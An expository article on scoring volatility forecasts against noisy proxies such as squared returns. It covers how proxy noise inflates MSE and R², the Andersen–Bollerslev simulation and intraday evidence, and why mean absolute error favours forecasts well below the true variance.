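# Scoring volatility forecasts when the true variance cannot be observed

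## What a volatility forecast predicts and why the target cannot be observed

Volatility measures how far the price of a financial asset tends to move, up or down, over a given period. Traders use volatility forecasts to price options, fund managers to decide how much of each asset to hold, and banks to estimate how much they could lose in a day. They can forecast volatility because the size of price moves is partly predictable, even though the direction mostly isn't. Large moves tend to follow large moves, and small moves tend to follow small ones. Economists call this volatility clustering, and Benoit Mandelbrot noted it in 1963.

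Econometricians have since built many models that exploit the clustering. Bollerslev (2023), in *The story of GARCH*, describes an "arms race" that produced a long string of acronyms. Working out which model forecasts best is difficult because nobody can observe the variance that the models predict, even after the day is over.

### One day's return

The usual starting point is an equation for the return, which is the percentage change in the price over day $t$:

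$$r_t = \sigma_t z_t$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the scale of movement for that day and $z_t$ is a random draw with mean zero and variance one. A forecaster can hope to predict only the scale. The equation leaves out any average upward or downward drift, which matters little over a single day. *Answering the Skeptics* (Andersen and Bollerslev, 1998) treats predictable drift as second-order at the daily horizon, and anyone who disagrees can subtract the expected return first.

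Suppose an exchange rate moves by 1% in a day. This takes a draw of $z = 1.25$ on a calm day with $\sigma = 0.8\%$, and a draw of $z = 0.4$ on a turbulent day with $\sigma = 2.5\%$. Neither draw is unusual if draws follow a normal distribution. A draw at least as large as 1.25 in either direction occurs about 21% of the time, and one within 0.4 of zero about 31% of the time. The 1% move favours the calm day by odds of only about 1.5 to 1, even though the variance of the turbulent day (6.25, in squared percent) is nearly ten times that of the calm day (0.64).

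If we could repeat the same day a thousand times, with the same $\sigma$ and a fresh $z$ each time, we could estimate $\sigma$ precisely from the spread of the returns, but each day happens only once. Pooling a day with its neighbours helps only to the extent that $\sigma$ stayed constant across them, and we forecast volatility because it changes. Patton (2007), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, the working version of the paper usually cited as Patton (2011), places volatility in a wider class of targets that stay hidden even after the event, such as the true growth rate of an economy, as opposed to the announced one.

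### Conditional variance, integrated variance and volatility

Three quantities go by similar names in this literature, and some of the confusion about scoring comes from mixing them up.

The conditional variance is the variance of the next period's return given the information available beforehand:

$$\sigma_t^2 = \mathrm{Var}(r_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}) = E(r_t^2 \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1})$$

The symbol $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$ stands for that information, and the second equality holds because the expected return is zero. The conditional variance therefore depends on the information as well as on the asset. In Patton's set-up, the information always includes past returns and may include more, such as returns over short intervals within earlier days. Someone who saw every tick yesterday has a different conditional variance for today from someone who saw only the closing price, and both can be correct.

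Integrated variance starts from a finer picture, in which the price moves continuously and its moment-to-moment variance $\sigma^2(\tau)$ changes during the day. Adding that variance up over the day gives

$$IV_t = \int_{t-1}^{t} \sigma^2(\tau)\, d\tau$$

This total is random when seen from the day before, since news may arrive at noon. Andersen and Bollerslev regard it as the relevant notion of a day's volatility when prices move continuously, partly because option pricing theory depends on it. The link between the two variances is simple. In a model without drift or sudden jumps in the price, the conditional variance is the expected value of the integrated variance, $\sigma_t^2 = E(IV_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1})$. (If the price can jump, a broader total that also counts the squared jumps takes the place of $IV_t$.)

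Suppose a central bank will announce a decision tomorrow, and the day is equally likely to be calm, with an integrated variance of 0.64, or turbulent, with an integrated variance of 6.25. Given what is known tonight, the conditional variance is the average of the two, 3.445. A forecast of 3.445 is correct, even though the integrated variance will not equal it.

Volatility, the third quantity, is the square root of a variance. Andersen and Bollerslev use the word for both $\sigma$ and $\sigma^2$, which causes no problems in their paper, but squaring an average volatility does not generally give the average variance. In the central bank example, the square root of the conditional variance is 1.86%, while the average of the two possible volatilities is 1.65%. Squaring a forecast of 1.65% gives a variance of 2.72, about a fifth too low.

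This happens in practice. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compared volatility forecasts from standard econometric models and from large neural networks pre-trained on many kinds of time series, and squared the forecasts to score them as variances. The variance measured afterwards exceeded the squared forecast by 3 to 72% on average, depending on the model and horizon. Ordinary forecasting error may account for some of this gap, but squaring even a perfect forecast of average volatility would underestimate average variance.

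### Three simple forecasters

Write $h_t$ for a forecast of day $t$'s variance, fixed before the day begins. The crudest of the common methods averages the squared returns of the last 60 trading days:

$$h_t = \frac{1}{60}\sum_{j=1}^{60} r_{t-j}^2$$

RiskMetrics, a method that the bank J.P. Morgan made public in the 1990s, updates yesterday's forecast with yesterday's squared return:

$$h_t = 0.94\,h_{t-1} + 0.06\,r_{t-1}^2$$

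The weight on each past squared return therefore shrinks by 6% a day, and about half the total weight falls on the most recent eleven days.

The GARCH(1,1) model (the letters stand for generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity) has the same shape, with a constant added and the weights left free:

$$h_t = \omega + \alpha\, r_{t-1}^2 + \beta\, h_{t-1}$$

Researchers usually estimate the three parameters by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed returns most probable. Andersen and Bollerslev used daily returns of the Deutschmark against the dollar from October 1987 to September 1992, and got $\omega = 0.022$, $\alpha = 0.068$ and $\beta = 0.898$. Because $\alpha + \beta$ is slightly below one, the forecast gradually returns to a long-run variance of $\omega/(1-\alpha-\beta)$, here about 0.65, or a daily volatility of 0.8%. A shock to the variance loses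 half its effect in about 20 trading days, whereas RiskMetrics forecasts do not return to a long-run level.

Suppose all three forecasts are at a variance of 1 and the price then moves by 3%, for a squared return of 9. If the day that drops out of the 60-day window had a squared return of 1, the rolling average rises to 1.13. RiskMetrics rises to 1.48, and GARCH, with the Deutschmark parameters, to 1.53. Sixty days later, the rolling average falls abruptly as the 3% day leaves the window, even if nothing happens in the market that day.

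GARCH(1,1) is older than most competing models and simpler than nearly all of them, but Bollerslev, who devised it, reports that it is surprisingly hard to beat at forecasting. Hansen and Lunde (2001), in *A Comparison of Volatility Models*, compared 330 models on the Deutschmark–dollar exchange rate and IBM shares and found none that did significantly better than GARCH(1,1).

### Forecasting days that the model has not seen

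That comparison was out-of-sample, as any serious comparison must be. Hansen and Lunde estimated their models on returns from a period of $R$ days, then evaluated the forecasts on a later period of $n$ days that played no part in the estimation. Most of the models had statistically significant extra lags (terms reaching back two days instead of one) in the estimation period, but the versions with extra lags rarely did better in the evaluation period. A more flexible model can fit chance patterns in the estimation data that do not recur.

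The simplest design estimates the parameters once. Andersen and Bollerslev estimated them on the five years to September 1992, then forecast each of the next 260 weekdays, using new returns but keeping $\omega$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed. Because markets change, parameters from 1992 may suit 2002 badly. The common remedy is rolling re-estimation, which estimates the parameters on the most recent $R$ days, forecasts the next day, then moves the window forward and repeats. *GNAR-HARX Models for Realised Volatility* (2025) evaluates its one-day-ahead forecasts within a rolling window of this kind. The 60-day average and RiskMetrics need no estimation, since their constants are fixed in advance, but they still need some past returns to produce a first forecast. Patton, comparing the two on IBM shares, set aside 272 days for this and scored the remaining 2,500.

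Competing models also have to be scored on the same days, because forecast errors are smaller in a quiet year than in a crash, regardless of skill. The foundation-model study therefore scored its 17 models on the same window of 1,764 forecasts per asset.

### Scoring against a stand-in

Researchers cannot observe the true variances, so they compare the forecasts $h_1, \dots, h_n$ with a proxy, an observable estimate $\hat\sigma_t^2$ that they compute after the day has ended. The oldest proxy is the day's squared return. Better proxies use prices from within the day. They include realised variance, which sums squared returns over short intervals, and the gap between the day's highest and lowest price.

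The squared return qualifies as a proxy because it is conditionally unbiased, which means that its expected value, given earlier information, equals the true variance:

$$E(\hat\sigma_t^2 \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}) = \sigma_t^2$$

This follows from the return equation, since $r_t^2 = \sigma_t^2 z_t^2$ and $z_t^2$ has an expected value of one. Unbiased means only that the errors cancel out on average, so a single squared return can still be far from the true variance. The 1% move earlier gives a squared return of 1 whether the true variance was 0.64 or 6.25.

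A loss function $L(\hat\sigma_t^2, h_t)$ turns the proxy and the forecast into a penalty for the day. Its expected loss is the penalty to expect in the long run, and researchers estimate it by averaging the daily penalties over the evaluation period. The most familiar loss functions give the mean absolute error and the mean squared error:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left|\hat\sigma_t^2 - h_t\right| \qquad\qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left(\hat\sigma_t^2 - h_t\right)^2$$

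The root mean squared error is $\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}}$. Taking the root puts the score in the units of the forecast and does not change which of two forecasts scores better on a given series.

These formulas compare variances, and *Structured SDEs for Realized GARCH* (2026) reports MSE and MAE in this form. Other papers take square roots first and compare volatilities. *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility* (2026) does this for MSE and MAE, and *Weekend Crypto Volatility and Monday Market Risk* (2026) does it for RMSE. So the RMSE may measure errors in variance in one paper and errors in volatility in another.

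In a four-day example, the forecast is a variance of 1 every day, and the returns are 0.5%, −1%, 0.2% and 2.5%. The squared returns are 0.25, 1, 0.04 and 6.25, so the absolute errors are 0.75, 0, 0.96 and 5.25. The MAE is 1.74, the MSE 7.26 and the RMSE 2.69. The last day accounts for three quarters of the absolute error and about 95% of the squared error. But the true variance may well have been exactly 1 on all four days, in which case the forecast was perfect and the errors came entirely from chance variation in the returns.

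Forecasters in other fields can usually observe what they predict. They can measure tomorrow's temperature or next month's sales with an error much smaller than the forecast error, so MAE and RMSE both measure how far the forecast was from the true value. Forecasting volatility is more like giving a 30% chance of rain, because whether it rains doesn't reveal whether 30% was right.

The choice of score can decide which model wins. In one of Hansen and Lunde's two data sets, mean squared error pointed to a model that was better than GARCH(1,1), but that result did not hold under other criteria such as mean absolute error. The scores may differ harmlessly in what they emphasize, or one may give the wrong answer because it is computed from a proxy instead of the true variance. Telling these apart requires knowing whether noise in the proxy changes the size of the score, so that a good forecast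 looks bad, and whether it changes the ranking, so that the worse of two forecasts comes out ahead.

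## How the noise in squared returns inflates error scores

Simple algebra gives the exact amount that noise in the proxy adds to a forecast's mean squared error. When the proxy is a squared return, this amount is often many times larger than the forecast's real error. In the 1990s, the resulting poor scores led critics to doubt that volatility models had much practical use.

### Splitting the squared error

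Write the proxy as the true variance plus noise:

$$\hat\sigma_t^2 = \sigma_t^2 + u_t, \qquad E(u_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}) = 0$$

The second equation restates that the proxy is conditionally unbiased. The squared error against the proxy is then

$$(\hat\sigma_t^2 - h_t)^2 = (\sigma_t^2 - h_t)^2 + 2(\sigma_t^2 - h_t)\,u_t + u_t^2$$

The middle term averages zero. The gap between the true variance and the forecast depends only on information from before the day began, and the noise has mean zero given that information. This leaves

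$$E(\hat\sigma_t^2 - h_t)^2 = E(\sigma_t^2 - h_t)^2 + E(u_t^2)$$

The forecast $h_t$ does not appear in the last term, so the noise adds the same amount to the expected score of every forecast of the same series, including a perfect one.

For the squared return, the noise is $u_t = \sigma_t^2(z_t^2 - 1)$, and its variance on a given day is

$$E(u_t^2 \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}) = (\kappa - 1)\,\sigma_t^4, \qquad \kappa = E(z_t^4)$$

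Here $\kappa$ is the kurtosis of the draws, which is larger when extreme draws are more common. Normal draws have a kurtosis of 3, so the noise term is $2\sigma_t^4$. If the true variance and the forecast are both 1 every day, the expected MSE is 2 and the RMSE settles near 1.41, even though the forecast is perfect. Daily returns usually have fatter tails than the normal distribution, which makes the noise term larger. Draws from a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom have a kurtosis of 6, so the noise term becomes $5\sigma_t^4$.

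The noise grows with the square of the variance, so most of it comes from turbulent days. With normal draws, it is 0.82 on the calm day in the earlier example (a variance of 0.64) and 78 on the turbulent day (a variance of 6.25).

The noise is also lopsided. Lopez (1999), in *Evaluating the Predictive Accuracy of Volatility Models*, calculated that with normal draws the squared return comes within 50% of the true variance on only about 26% of days. It is less than half the true variance on more than half of all days, balanced by rarer days when it is far too high. Even so, Lopez listed nine studies from 1987 to 1996 that evaluated volatility models by mean squared error, and noted that such evaluations used squared returns almost exclusively.

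### The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression

Much of the 1990s literature reported a different score, the $R^2$ of a regression. The method comes from Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, who used it on business economists' predictions of national output, consumption, investment and industrial production. They regressed the outcomes on the forecasts. For volatility, the proxy takes the place of the outcome:

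$$\hat\sigma_t^2 = a + b\,h_t + e_t$$

If $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the forecasts need no systematic correction. A slope below one means that the forecasts swing too widely, so the high ones tend to be too high and the low ones too low. Mincer and Zarnowitz tested the two conditions jointly, and split the mean squared error to match:

$$E(\hat\sigma_t^2 - h_t)^2 = \left[E(\hat\sigma_t^2 - h_t)\right]^2 + (1-b)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(h_t) + (1 - R^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\sigma_t^2)$$

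The three terms are the error from being wrong on average, the error from forecasts that vary too much or too little, and the error that remains after a linear correction of the forecasts. The proxy's noise adds only to the last term.

The $R^2$ is the share of the proxy's variance that the fitted line accounts for, so it ignores forecast errors that a straight-line correction would remove. If the true variance were observable, a forecast that was always half of it would have an $R^2$ of 1. Mincer and Zarnowitz themselves warned that $R^2$ is "not a generally useful measure of forecasting accuracy".

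A noisy proxy affects the test of $a$ and $b$ much less than it affects the $R^2$. Patton and Sheppard (2007) point out in *Evaluating Volatility and Correlation Forecasts* that the estimates of both coefficients remain unbiased when a conditionally unbiased proxy replaces the true variance. The test remains valid, but the estimates become less precise, so it misses more bad forecasts. Errors in the forecasts do more harm. They arise because researchers have to estimate the model's parameters, and Andersen and Bollerslev note that they pull the estimated slope below one.

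Some researchers worried that a few huge squared returns would dominate the regression, so they regressed the absolute return on $\sqrt{h_t}$ instead. With normal returns, a perfect forecast then gets a slope of about 0.80 instead of 1, because the expected absolute return is only 0.80 times $\sigma_t$. In the logarithmic version, a perfect forecast gets a slope of 1 but an intercept of about −1.27. Patton and Sheppard show that in both cases the usual test will reject a perfect forecast once the sample is long enough.

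### The dispute over low R²

By the mid-1990s the evidence on volatility models looked contradictory. Andersen and Bollerslev (1997) noted in *Answering the Critics*, the working version of their 1998 paper, that most studies found highly significant parameters and very persistent volatility when they fitted the models, yet the forecasts did badly by standard criteria.

The published version lists $R^2$ values from several studies. A GARCH(1,1) model of weekly returns on the S&P 100 index had an $R^2$ of 0.039 for 1983–1989, and a similar model of monthly US stock returns for 1835–1925 had 0.067. The figure was 0.024 in one study of daily Deutschmark returns and ranged from 0.001 to 0.045 for five weekly dollar exchange rates. Most of these studies scored models on the same data used to estimate their parameters, which, if anything, makes a model look better.

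A model that explains 4% of the variation in squared returns appears to have little forecasting ability. Andersen and Bollerslev report that many readers drew this conclusion and suspected that the models were seriously misspecified. Figlewski had hoped to find the best method, but wrote in *Forecasting Volatility* (1997), a monograph on forecasting for option pricing, that he had been more successful at uncovering flaws.

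Jorion (1995), in *Predicting Volatility in the Foreign Exchange Market*, found that the volatilities implied by currency option prices outperformed time-series models, even when he estimated the models' parameters with hindsight. Andersen and Bollerslev were replying to the claim that a low $R^2$ makes a model useless. Their explanation of why every forecast has a low $R^2$ does not answer Jorion's finding, which concerns which of two forecasts is better.

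### Why a correct model scores so low

Suppose a forecaster knows the conditional variance exactly, so that $h_t = \sigma_t^2$. The regression then has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, and its $R^2$ is the variance of $\sigma_t^2$ divided by the variance of $r_t^2$. Let $\mu$ be the long-run average of $\sigma_t^2$, and let $v = \mathrm{Var}(\sigma_t^2)/\mu^2$ measure how much the true variance moves around relative to that average. Since $E(r_t^4) = \kappa E(\sigma_t^4)$ when the kurtosis of the draws is constant,

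$$R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\sigma_t^2)}{\mathrm{Var}(r_t^2)} = \frac{v}{\kappa v + (\kappa - 1)} < \frac{1}{\kappa}$$

With normal draws, the $R^2$ of a perfect forecast is therefore below 1/3. With the fat-tailed draws above, which have a kurtosis of 6, it is below 1/6. Realistic values are far below these limits, because a perfect forecast gets close to them only if the true variance fluctuates enormously. Even if the standard deviation of the true variance equalled its mean ($v = 1$), normal draws would give an $R^2$ of only 0.2.

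For a GARCH(1,1) model the formula reduces to

$$R^2 = \frac{\alpha^2}{1 - \beta^2 - 2\alpha\beta}$$

Andersen and Bollerslev also estimated the model for the yen against the dollar over the same five years, and got $\alpha = 0.104$ and $\beta = 0.844$, compared with $\alpha = 0.068$ and $\beta = 0.898$ for the Deutschmark. They report population values of $R^2$ (what an unlimited sample would give if the model were exactly right) of 0.064 for the mark and 0.096 for the yen. With the mark's parameters and normal draws, the standard deviation of the true variance is about 40% of its mean, so $v$ is about 0.16. The relative variance of the squared return is then about $3 \times 0.16 + 2 = 2.48$, so knowing the true variance every day would explain about $0.16/2.48$, or 6%, of the variation in squared returns.

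Over the 260 weekdays that Andersen and Bollerslev forecast, the actual $R^2$ was 0.047 for the mark and about 0.025 for the yen. Both are in the range that critics had found disappointing and somewhat below what a correct model would produce on average. They are also sensitive to the time of measurement, and fell to 0.021 and 0.012 when daily returns were measured at midnight Greenwich time instead of noon.

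The calculation assumes that GARCH is correct, so it cannot confirm the model, and a worthless model would also have a low $R^2$. But the calculation does show that an $R^2$ of 0.05 is no evidence against GARCH, and that a much higher value against daily squared returns would have been suspicious.

### A market in which the truth is known

To find out how good the forecasts really were, Andersen and Bollerslev first simulated a market in which they could see the variance. The simulated price moves continuously, and its moment-to-moment variance wanders randomly around a long-run level. They chose the parameters to match the daily GARCH estimates for each currency and simulated a million days. Their target was integrated variance, the day's total variance. The squared error splits in the same way for this target, because the squared return is also an unbiased estimate of integrated variance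 and its noise is unrelated to the forecast.

For the mark, the GARCH forecast had a mean squared error of 0.084 against the integrated variance and 1.221 against the squared return. Noise accounts for 1.138 of the second figure, or about 93%. This agrees with the $2\sigma^4$ formula, because the integrated variance in the simulation has a mean of 0.636 and a variance of 0.166, so twice its average square is $2 \times (0.636^2 + 0.166)$, or about 1.14. For the yen, the two mean squared errors were 0.097 and 0.944, with noise of 0.842.

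The simulation also gives the $R^2$ that a researcher with perfect measurements would find. The forecast's error of 0.084 is about half of the integrated variance's variance of 0.166, so the model explains about 50% of the variation, and the same holds for the yen. The unexplained half comes partly from news that arrives during the day and partly from the forecast's use of daily returns alone, which someone who had watched the price continuously could improve on.

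Suppose a rival forecast for the mark has a mean squared error of 0.126 against the integrated variance, 50% higher than the GARCH forecast's. Its RMSE is 22% higher, since $\sqrt{1.5} = 1.22$. Against squared returns, the noise adds 1.138 to both mean squared errors, and the percentage gap nearly vanishes. The table also shows the scores when the daily squared return is replaced by the sum of squared returns over shorter intervals in the day. The rival's mean squared errors are the GARCH values plus 0.042.

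| Mark simulation, scored against | Noise variance | GARCH RMSE | Rival RMSE | Rival worse by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily squared return | 1.138 | 1.105 | 1.124 | 1.7% |
| Eight-hour squared returns, summed | 0.381 | 0.682 | 0.712 | 4% |
| Hourly squared returns, summed | 0.048 | 0.363 | 0.417 | 15% |
| Five-minute squared returns, summed | 0.004 | 0.297 | 0.361 | 22% |
| Integrated variance itself | 0 | 0.290 | 0.355 | 22% |

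A researcher who saw RMSEs of 1.105 and 1.124 would probably call the two models equally good. The absolute difference in mean squared error is the same 0.042 in every row. But with daily squared returns, both errors also include a large random quantity, so a year or two of data may not be enough to detect the difference.

The sums in the middle rows are realised variances, which are less noisy because the errors from a day's many short returns partly cancel. Andersen and Bollerslev also tried the daily range, scaled and squared, and got a noise variance of 0.103 for the mark, comparable to summing squared two- or three-hour returns.

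### The same forecasts with better measurements

The simulation assumes no sudden jumps, no gap between buying and selling prices, and no regular daily pattern in trading. The test on real exchange rates does not need these assumptions. Andersen and Bollerslev used Reuters interbank quotes for the whole forecast year to compute 74,880 five-minute returns, or 288 for each of the 260 weekdays. They kept the same GARCH forecasts and changed only the proxy on the left-hand side of the regression.

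| Squared returns summed over the day | Mark, simulated R² | Mark, actual R² | Yen, simulated R² | Yen, actual R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily (one return) | 0.063 | 0.047 | 0.089 | 0.025 |
| Every eight hours | 0.151 | 0.133 | 0.198 | 0.095 |
| Hourly | 0.383 | 0.331 | 0.419 | 0.237 |
| Every five minutes | 0.483 | 0.479 | 0.488 | 0.392 |
| Perfect measurement | 0.495 | – | 0.495 | – |

(The simulated daily values are slightly below the 0.064 and 0.096 above because the continuous price model satisfies the GARCH equations only approximately.)

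The $R^2$ for the mark rose about tenfold, to almost exactly the simulated value. This is much stronger evidence for the model than the argument about ceilings, because a worthless forecast would have kept a low $R^2$ however well the researchers measured the outcome.

The yen's $R^2$ figures rose even more in proportion, but stayed below the simulated values at every interval. Andersen and Bollerslev attribute part of the shortfall to a few sharp rises in the yen. Without the two days of highest measured variance, the five-minute $R^2$ rises from 0.392 to 0.456. Dropping days after the fact is a weak defence of a forecast, since those days may matter most to its users, but it does show how much two days out of 260 can move an $R^2$. The evidence covers only two currencies and one year, but it is enough to reject the claim that standard models can't forecast daily volatility.

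### Removing the noise from the score

Since the noise adds a fixed amount to the expected squared error, a researcher who can estimate that amount can subtract it. Andersen, Bollerslev and Meddahi (2005), in *Correcting the Errors*, worked out how to do this for realised variance. If the day contains $m$ equally spaced returns and $m$ is large, the variance of the noise is approximately

$$\frac{2}{m}\,E\!\left(\int_{t-1}^{t}\sigma^4(\tau)\,d\tau\right)$$

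With a single return and a constant variance, the expression becomes $2\sigma^4$. Researchers can estimate the integral from the fourth powers of the intraday returns, without assuming a particular volatility model. To correct the $R^2$, they multiply it by the variance of the realised variance and divide by that variance less the variance of the noise. In the mark simulation, the variance of the squared return is about 1.304 and that of the integrated variance is 0.166. Multiplying the measured $R^2$ of 0.063 by the ratio of the two, about 7.9, gives 0.495.

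In real data the approximation needs many returns per day, so the correction doesn't work for a study that has only daily prices. Andersen and colleagues found the approximation accurate in simulations with returns over half an hour or less. When they applied it to earlier forecasts of exchange-rate volatility, which used half-hourly returns, the $R^2$ rose by up to 40%. So even proxies much better than the daily squared return had made the forecasts look noticeably worse than they were.

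### What the level of a score can reveal

Few published comparisons make this correction, and an RMSE against squared returns mostly reflects how volatile the asset was. If returns are normal and an asset's true variance is 2 every day, a perfect forecaster will have an RMSE of about 2.83. If a calmer asset has a true variance of 0.64, a forecaster who always predicts double that will have an RMSE of about 1.11. Anyone who compared the two numbers would choose the wrong forecaster. Dividing by the average variance would help adjust for scale, but the perfect forecaster would still have a relative RMSE of 1.41, which looks very poor to anyone used to forecasts of sales or temperature.

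Lopez extended the criticism of noisy proxies to mean absolute error (MAE). With normal returns, a perfect forecast scored against squared returns has an expected absolute error of about 0.97 times the true variance, so an MAE nearly as large as the variance does not show that the forecast is wrong.

A high score under either measure is therefore weak evidence of a bad forecast. Patton stresses that noise raises the expected loss even where it leaves the ranking of forecasts intact. Squared errors on variances preserve the ranking on average, because the noise adds the same amount to every forecast's score. That argument depends on the cross term $2(\sigma_t^2 - h_t)u_t$ averaging zero, and it does not carry over to absolute errors, which do not expand into terms of this kind.

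## Why mean absolute error favours forecasts that are too low

Noise in the squared return inflates both squared error and mean absolute error (MAE), but under MAE it also changes which forecast scores best. If returns are normal, the forecast with the lowest expected MAE against squared returns is less than half the true variance. A researcher who ranks models by MAE can choose a forecast that is far too low over one that is exactly right.

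### The median minimises absolute error

Call the outcome $X$ and the forecast $h$, and suppose a forecaster raises $h$ by a tiny amount. The absolute error shrinks by that amount if the outcome is above the forecast, and grows by the same amount if the outcome is below it. Raising the forecast therefore reduces the average error as long as the outcome is above it more than half the time. For an outcome with a continuous distribution,

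$$\frac{d}{dh}E|X-h| = P(X<h) - P(X>h)$$

The right-hand side is zero when the outcome is equally likely to fall on either side of the forecast, so the best forecast is the median. The formula contains only probabilities, so how far the outcome lands above the forecast makes no difference. The corresponding expression for squared error is $2(h - E(X))$, which is zero at the mean. A single very large outcome can move the mean a long way.

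The four days in the earlier example had squared returns of 0.25, 1, 0.04 and 6.25. Every constant forecast from 0.25 to 1 has an MAE of 1.74, the lowest of any constant forecast. The constant forecast that minimises the MSE is the average, 1.885, which has an MAE of 2.18. If the last squared return had been 625 instead of 6.25, the average would have risen to about 157, but the constant forecasts from 0.25 to 1 would still have had the lowest MAE.

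Squared returns are skewed because they cannot fall below zero but can be many times the variance, so their median is below their mean. If returns are normal with mean zero, a forecast equal to the true variance is above the squared return on 68% of days and below it on 32%, so lowering the forecast slightly reduces the average absolute error. Lowering it further keeps reducing the error until the forecast reaches the median. A standard normal draw lies within 0.6745 of zero half the time, and $0.6745^2 = 0.455$, so the median of the squared return is $0.455\sigma_t^2$.

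According to Patton, the best forecast under MAE is $0.45\sigma_t^2$ for normal returns, $0.39\sigma_t^2$ for Student's t returns with ten degrees of freedom, and $0.34\sigma_t^2$ with six. Fewer degrees of freedom mean fatter tails, so rare large moves account for more of a given variance. Returns on ordinary days must therefore be smaller, which lowers the median squared return.

As volatilities, these forecasts are 33%, 37% and 41% too low. If returns are normal, a bank that sets a daily loss limit it expects to exceed on one day in 100 would exceed it on about one day in 17 if it used the MAE-optimal forecast in place of the true variance.

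### A forecast of zero can beat the truth

Suppose the true variance is 1 every day. The expected absolute error of a constant forecast $h$ against the squared return is

$$E|z^2-h| = 1 + h\left[2P(z^2<h)-1\right] - 2E\left[z^2\,\mathbf{1}(z^2<h)\right]$$

where the last term counts the squared draw only on days when it is below $h$. The scores in this table come from evaluating the formula for two distributions, not from a published study. The last column uses the result that normal noise adds 2 to every forecast's MSE.

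| Forecast | Expected MAE, normal returns | Expected MAE, t returns (6 d.f.) | Expected MSE, normal returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.00 |
| 0.343 | 0.864 | 0.894 | 2.43 |
| 0.455 | 0.857 | 0.901 | 2.30 |
| 1 (the true variance) | 0.968 | 1.073 | 2.00 |
| 1.1 | 1.007 | 1.122 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 1.516 | 1.694 | 3.00 |

With normal returns and a true variance of 1, forecasting the true variance gives a mean absolute error of 0.968, which matches the figure of about 0.97 that Lopez calculated. A forecast of 0.455 gives a lower error, 0.857. A forecast of zero, meaning that the price will not move at all, gives an error of 1.000, which is only 3% worse than the true variance and slightly better than a forecast 10% too high.

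With the fat-tailed returns, the true variance scores 1.073 on mean absolute error, which is worse than the forecast of zero. It is still worse with thinner tails, scoring 1.024 at ten degrees of freedom. MSE ranks the true variance first and gives the same score to a forecast of zero and a forecast of double the variance.

The MAE from forecasting the true variance and the lowest possible MAE are both proportional to the variance, so the same comparison holds when the variance changes from day to day. Multiplying every forecast from a correct GARCH model by 0.455 would reduce the expected MAE by 11% without adding any information about future volatility. A longer evaluation period would make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer, because the average absolute errors would settle closer to 0.857 times the average variance for the scaled forecasts and 0.968 times for the correct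 ones.

MAE ranks some pairs of forecasts correctly. If the true variance is 1 and two constant forecasts are both above it, the lower one is closer to both the truth and the median, so it scores better. The ranking becomes unreliable when at least one forecast is below the truth, which happens in most comparisons between serious models because their forecasts are too high on some days and too low on others.

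### Volatilities, logarithms and percentage errors

Many studies compute MAE on volatilities or log variances, partly to reduce the influence of extreme days. With squared returns as the proxy, this leaves the best forecast unchanged, because taking square roots or logarithms keeps the days in the same order and so doesn't change which day is the median. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) lists this property among the median's advantages over the mean. The median absolute return is $0.6745\sigma_t$ for normal returns, and squaring it gives $0.455\sigma_t^2$ again. Patton reports the same best forecasts for MAE on variances, volatilities and logs.

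The scores of other forecasts do depend on the scale. When MAE is computed on volatilities, with normal returns and a true volatility of 1, forecasting the true volatility gives an expected MAE of 0.535, forecasting 0.6745 gives 0.473 and forecasting zero gives 0.798. On logs, a forecast of zero has an infinite error. Both scales therefore score a forecast of zero worse than the true volatility, but on the volatility scale a forecast about a third too low still has an expected error 12% below that of the true volatility.

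Percentage errors have the opposite bias. The version that Patton calls MAE-prop (other authors call it MAPE or HMAE) divides the error by the forecast:

$$L(\hat\sigma_t^2, h_t) = \left|\frac{\hat\sigma_t^2}{h_t} - 1\right|$$

This penalty can never exceed 1 when the forecast is above the outcome, but it has no upper limit when the forecast is below. Forecasting too high is therefore safer, and with normal returns the best forecast under this penalty is $2.36\sigma_t^2$. In the example with a true variance of 1, forecasting the true variance still scores 0.968, but a forecast of 2.36 scores 0.752 and a forecast of 0.455 scores 1.88.

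In most other fields, forecasters compute percentage errors by dividing by the outcome. This would not work with squared returns, because many are close to zero. If returns are normal, the average percentage error would not converge to a finite value.

Patton argues that these conflicting biases explain why earlier studies, including one by Hansen and Lunde, often found that the best volatility model changed with the loss function. A model that tends to forecast high will look good under MAE-prop and bad under MAE, whether or not it is the better model.

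### The case for MAE, and the reply to it

*Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025) describes absolute error as a common response to the worry that a few extreme observations will decide a comparison. The worry is justified, because if returns are normally distributed and the forecast is perfect, the 5% of days with the largest moves account for about 60% of the expected squared error, but only 24% of the expected absolute error. Similarly, in *Structured SDEs for Realized GARCH*, the proposed model's MSE was 60 times as high on the Oslo stock index as on the Helsinki index, while its MAE was only 2.2 times as high. A few extreme days in Oslo probably account for most of that difference.

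*Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) points out that squared loss gives large errors disproportionate weight, and that the median is a more robust estimate of a distribution's centre than the mean. A researcher with 500 days of data that include one market crash might reasonably prefer mean absolute error, so that the crash does not dominate the score.

But this argument works best where the median and the mean are close together, as they are for daily returns. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) uses MAE for return forecasts because returns have heavy tails. The median and mean daily return are both about zero, so targeting the median makes little difference. For variance forecasts, the median and the mean are far apart, as the factor of 0.455 shows.

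Extreme days contribute much of the variance that a forecaster is trying to predict. With normal returns, the 5% of days with the largest moves supply 28% of the variance, and the quieter half of all days supplies only 7%. A score that reduces the influence of extreme days makes comparisons more stable, but it does so by changing the target from the variance to the median squared return. For someone who needs the variance, the result is a more stable estimate of the wrong ranking.

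If a user's loss is proportional to the absolute error, or the user wants the median, then MAE is the right score and the low forecast is the right forecast. A trader who wants to know how far the price will move on a typical day might be such a user. Patton does not reject MAE, but points out that these users aren't looking for the conditional variance.

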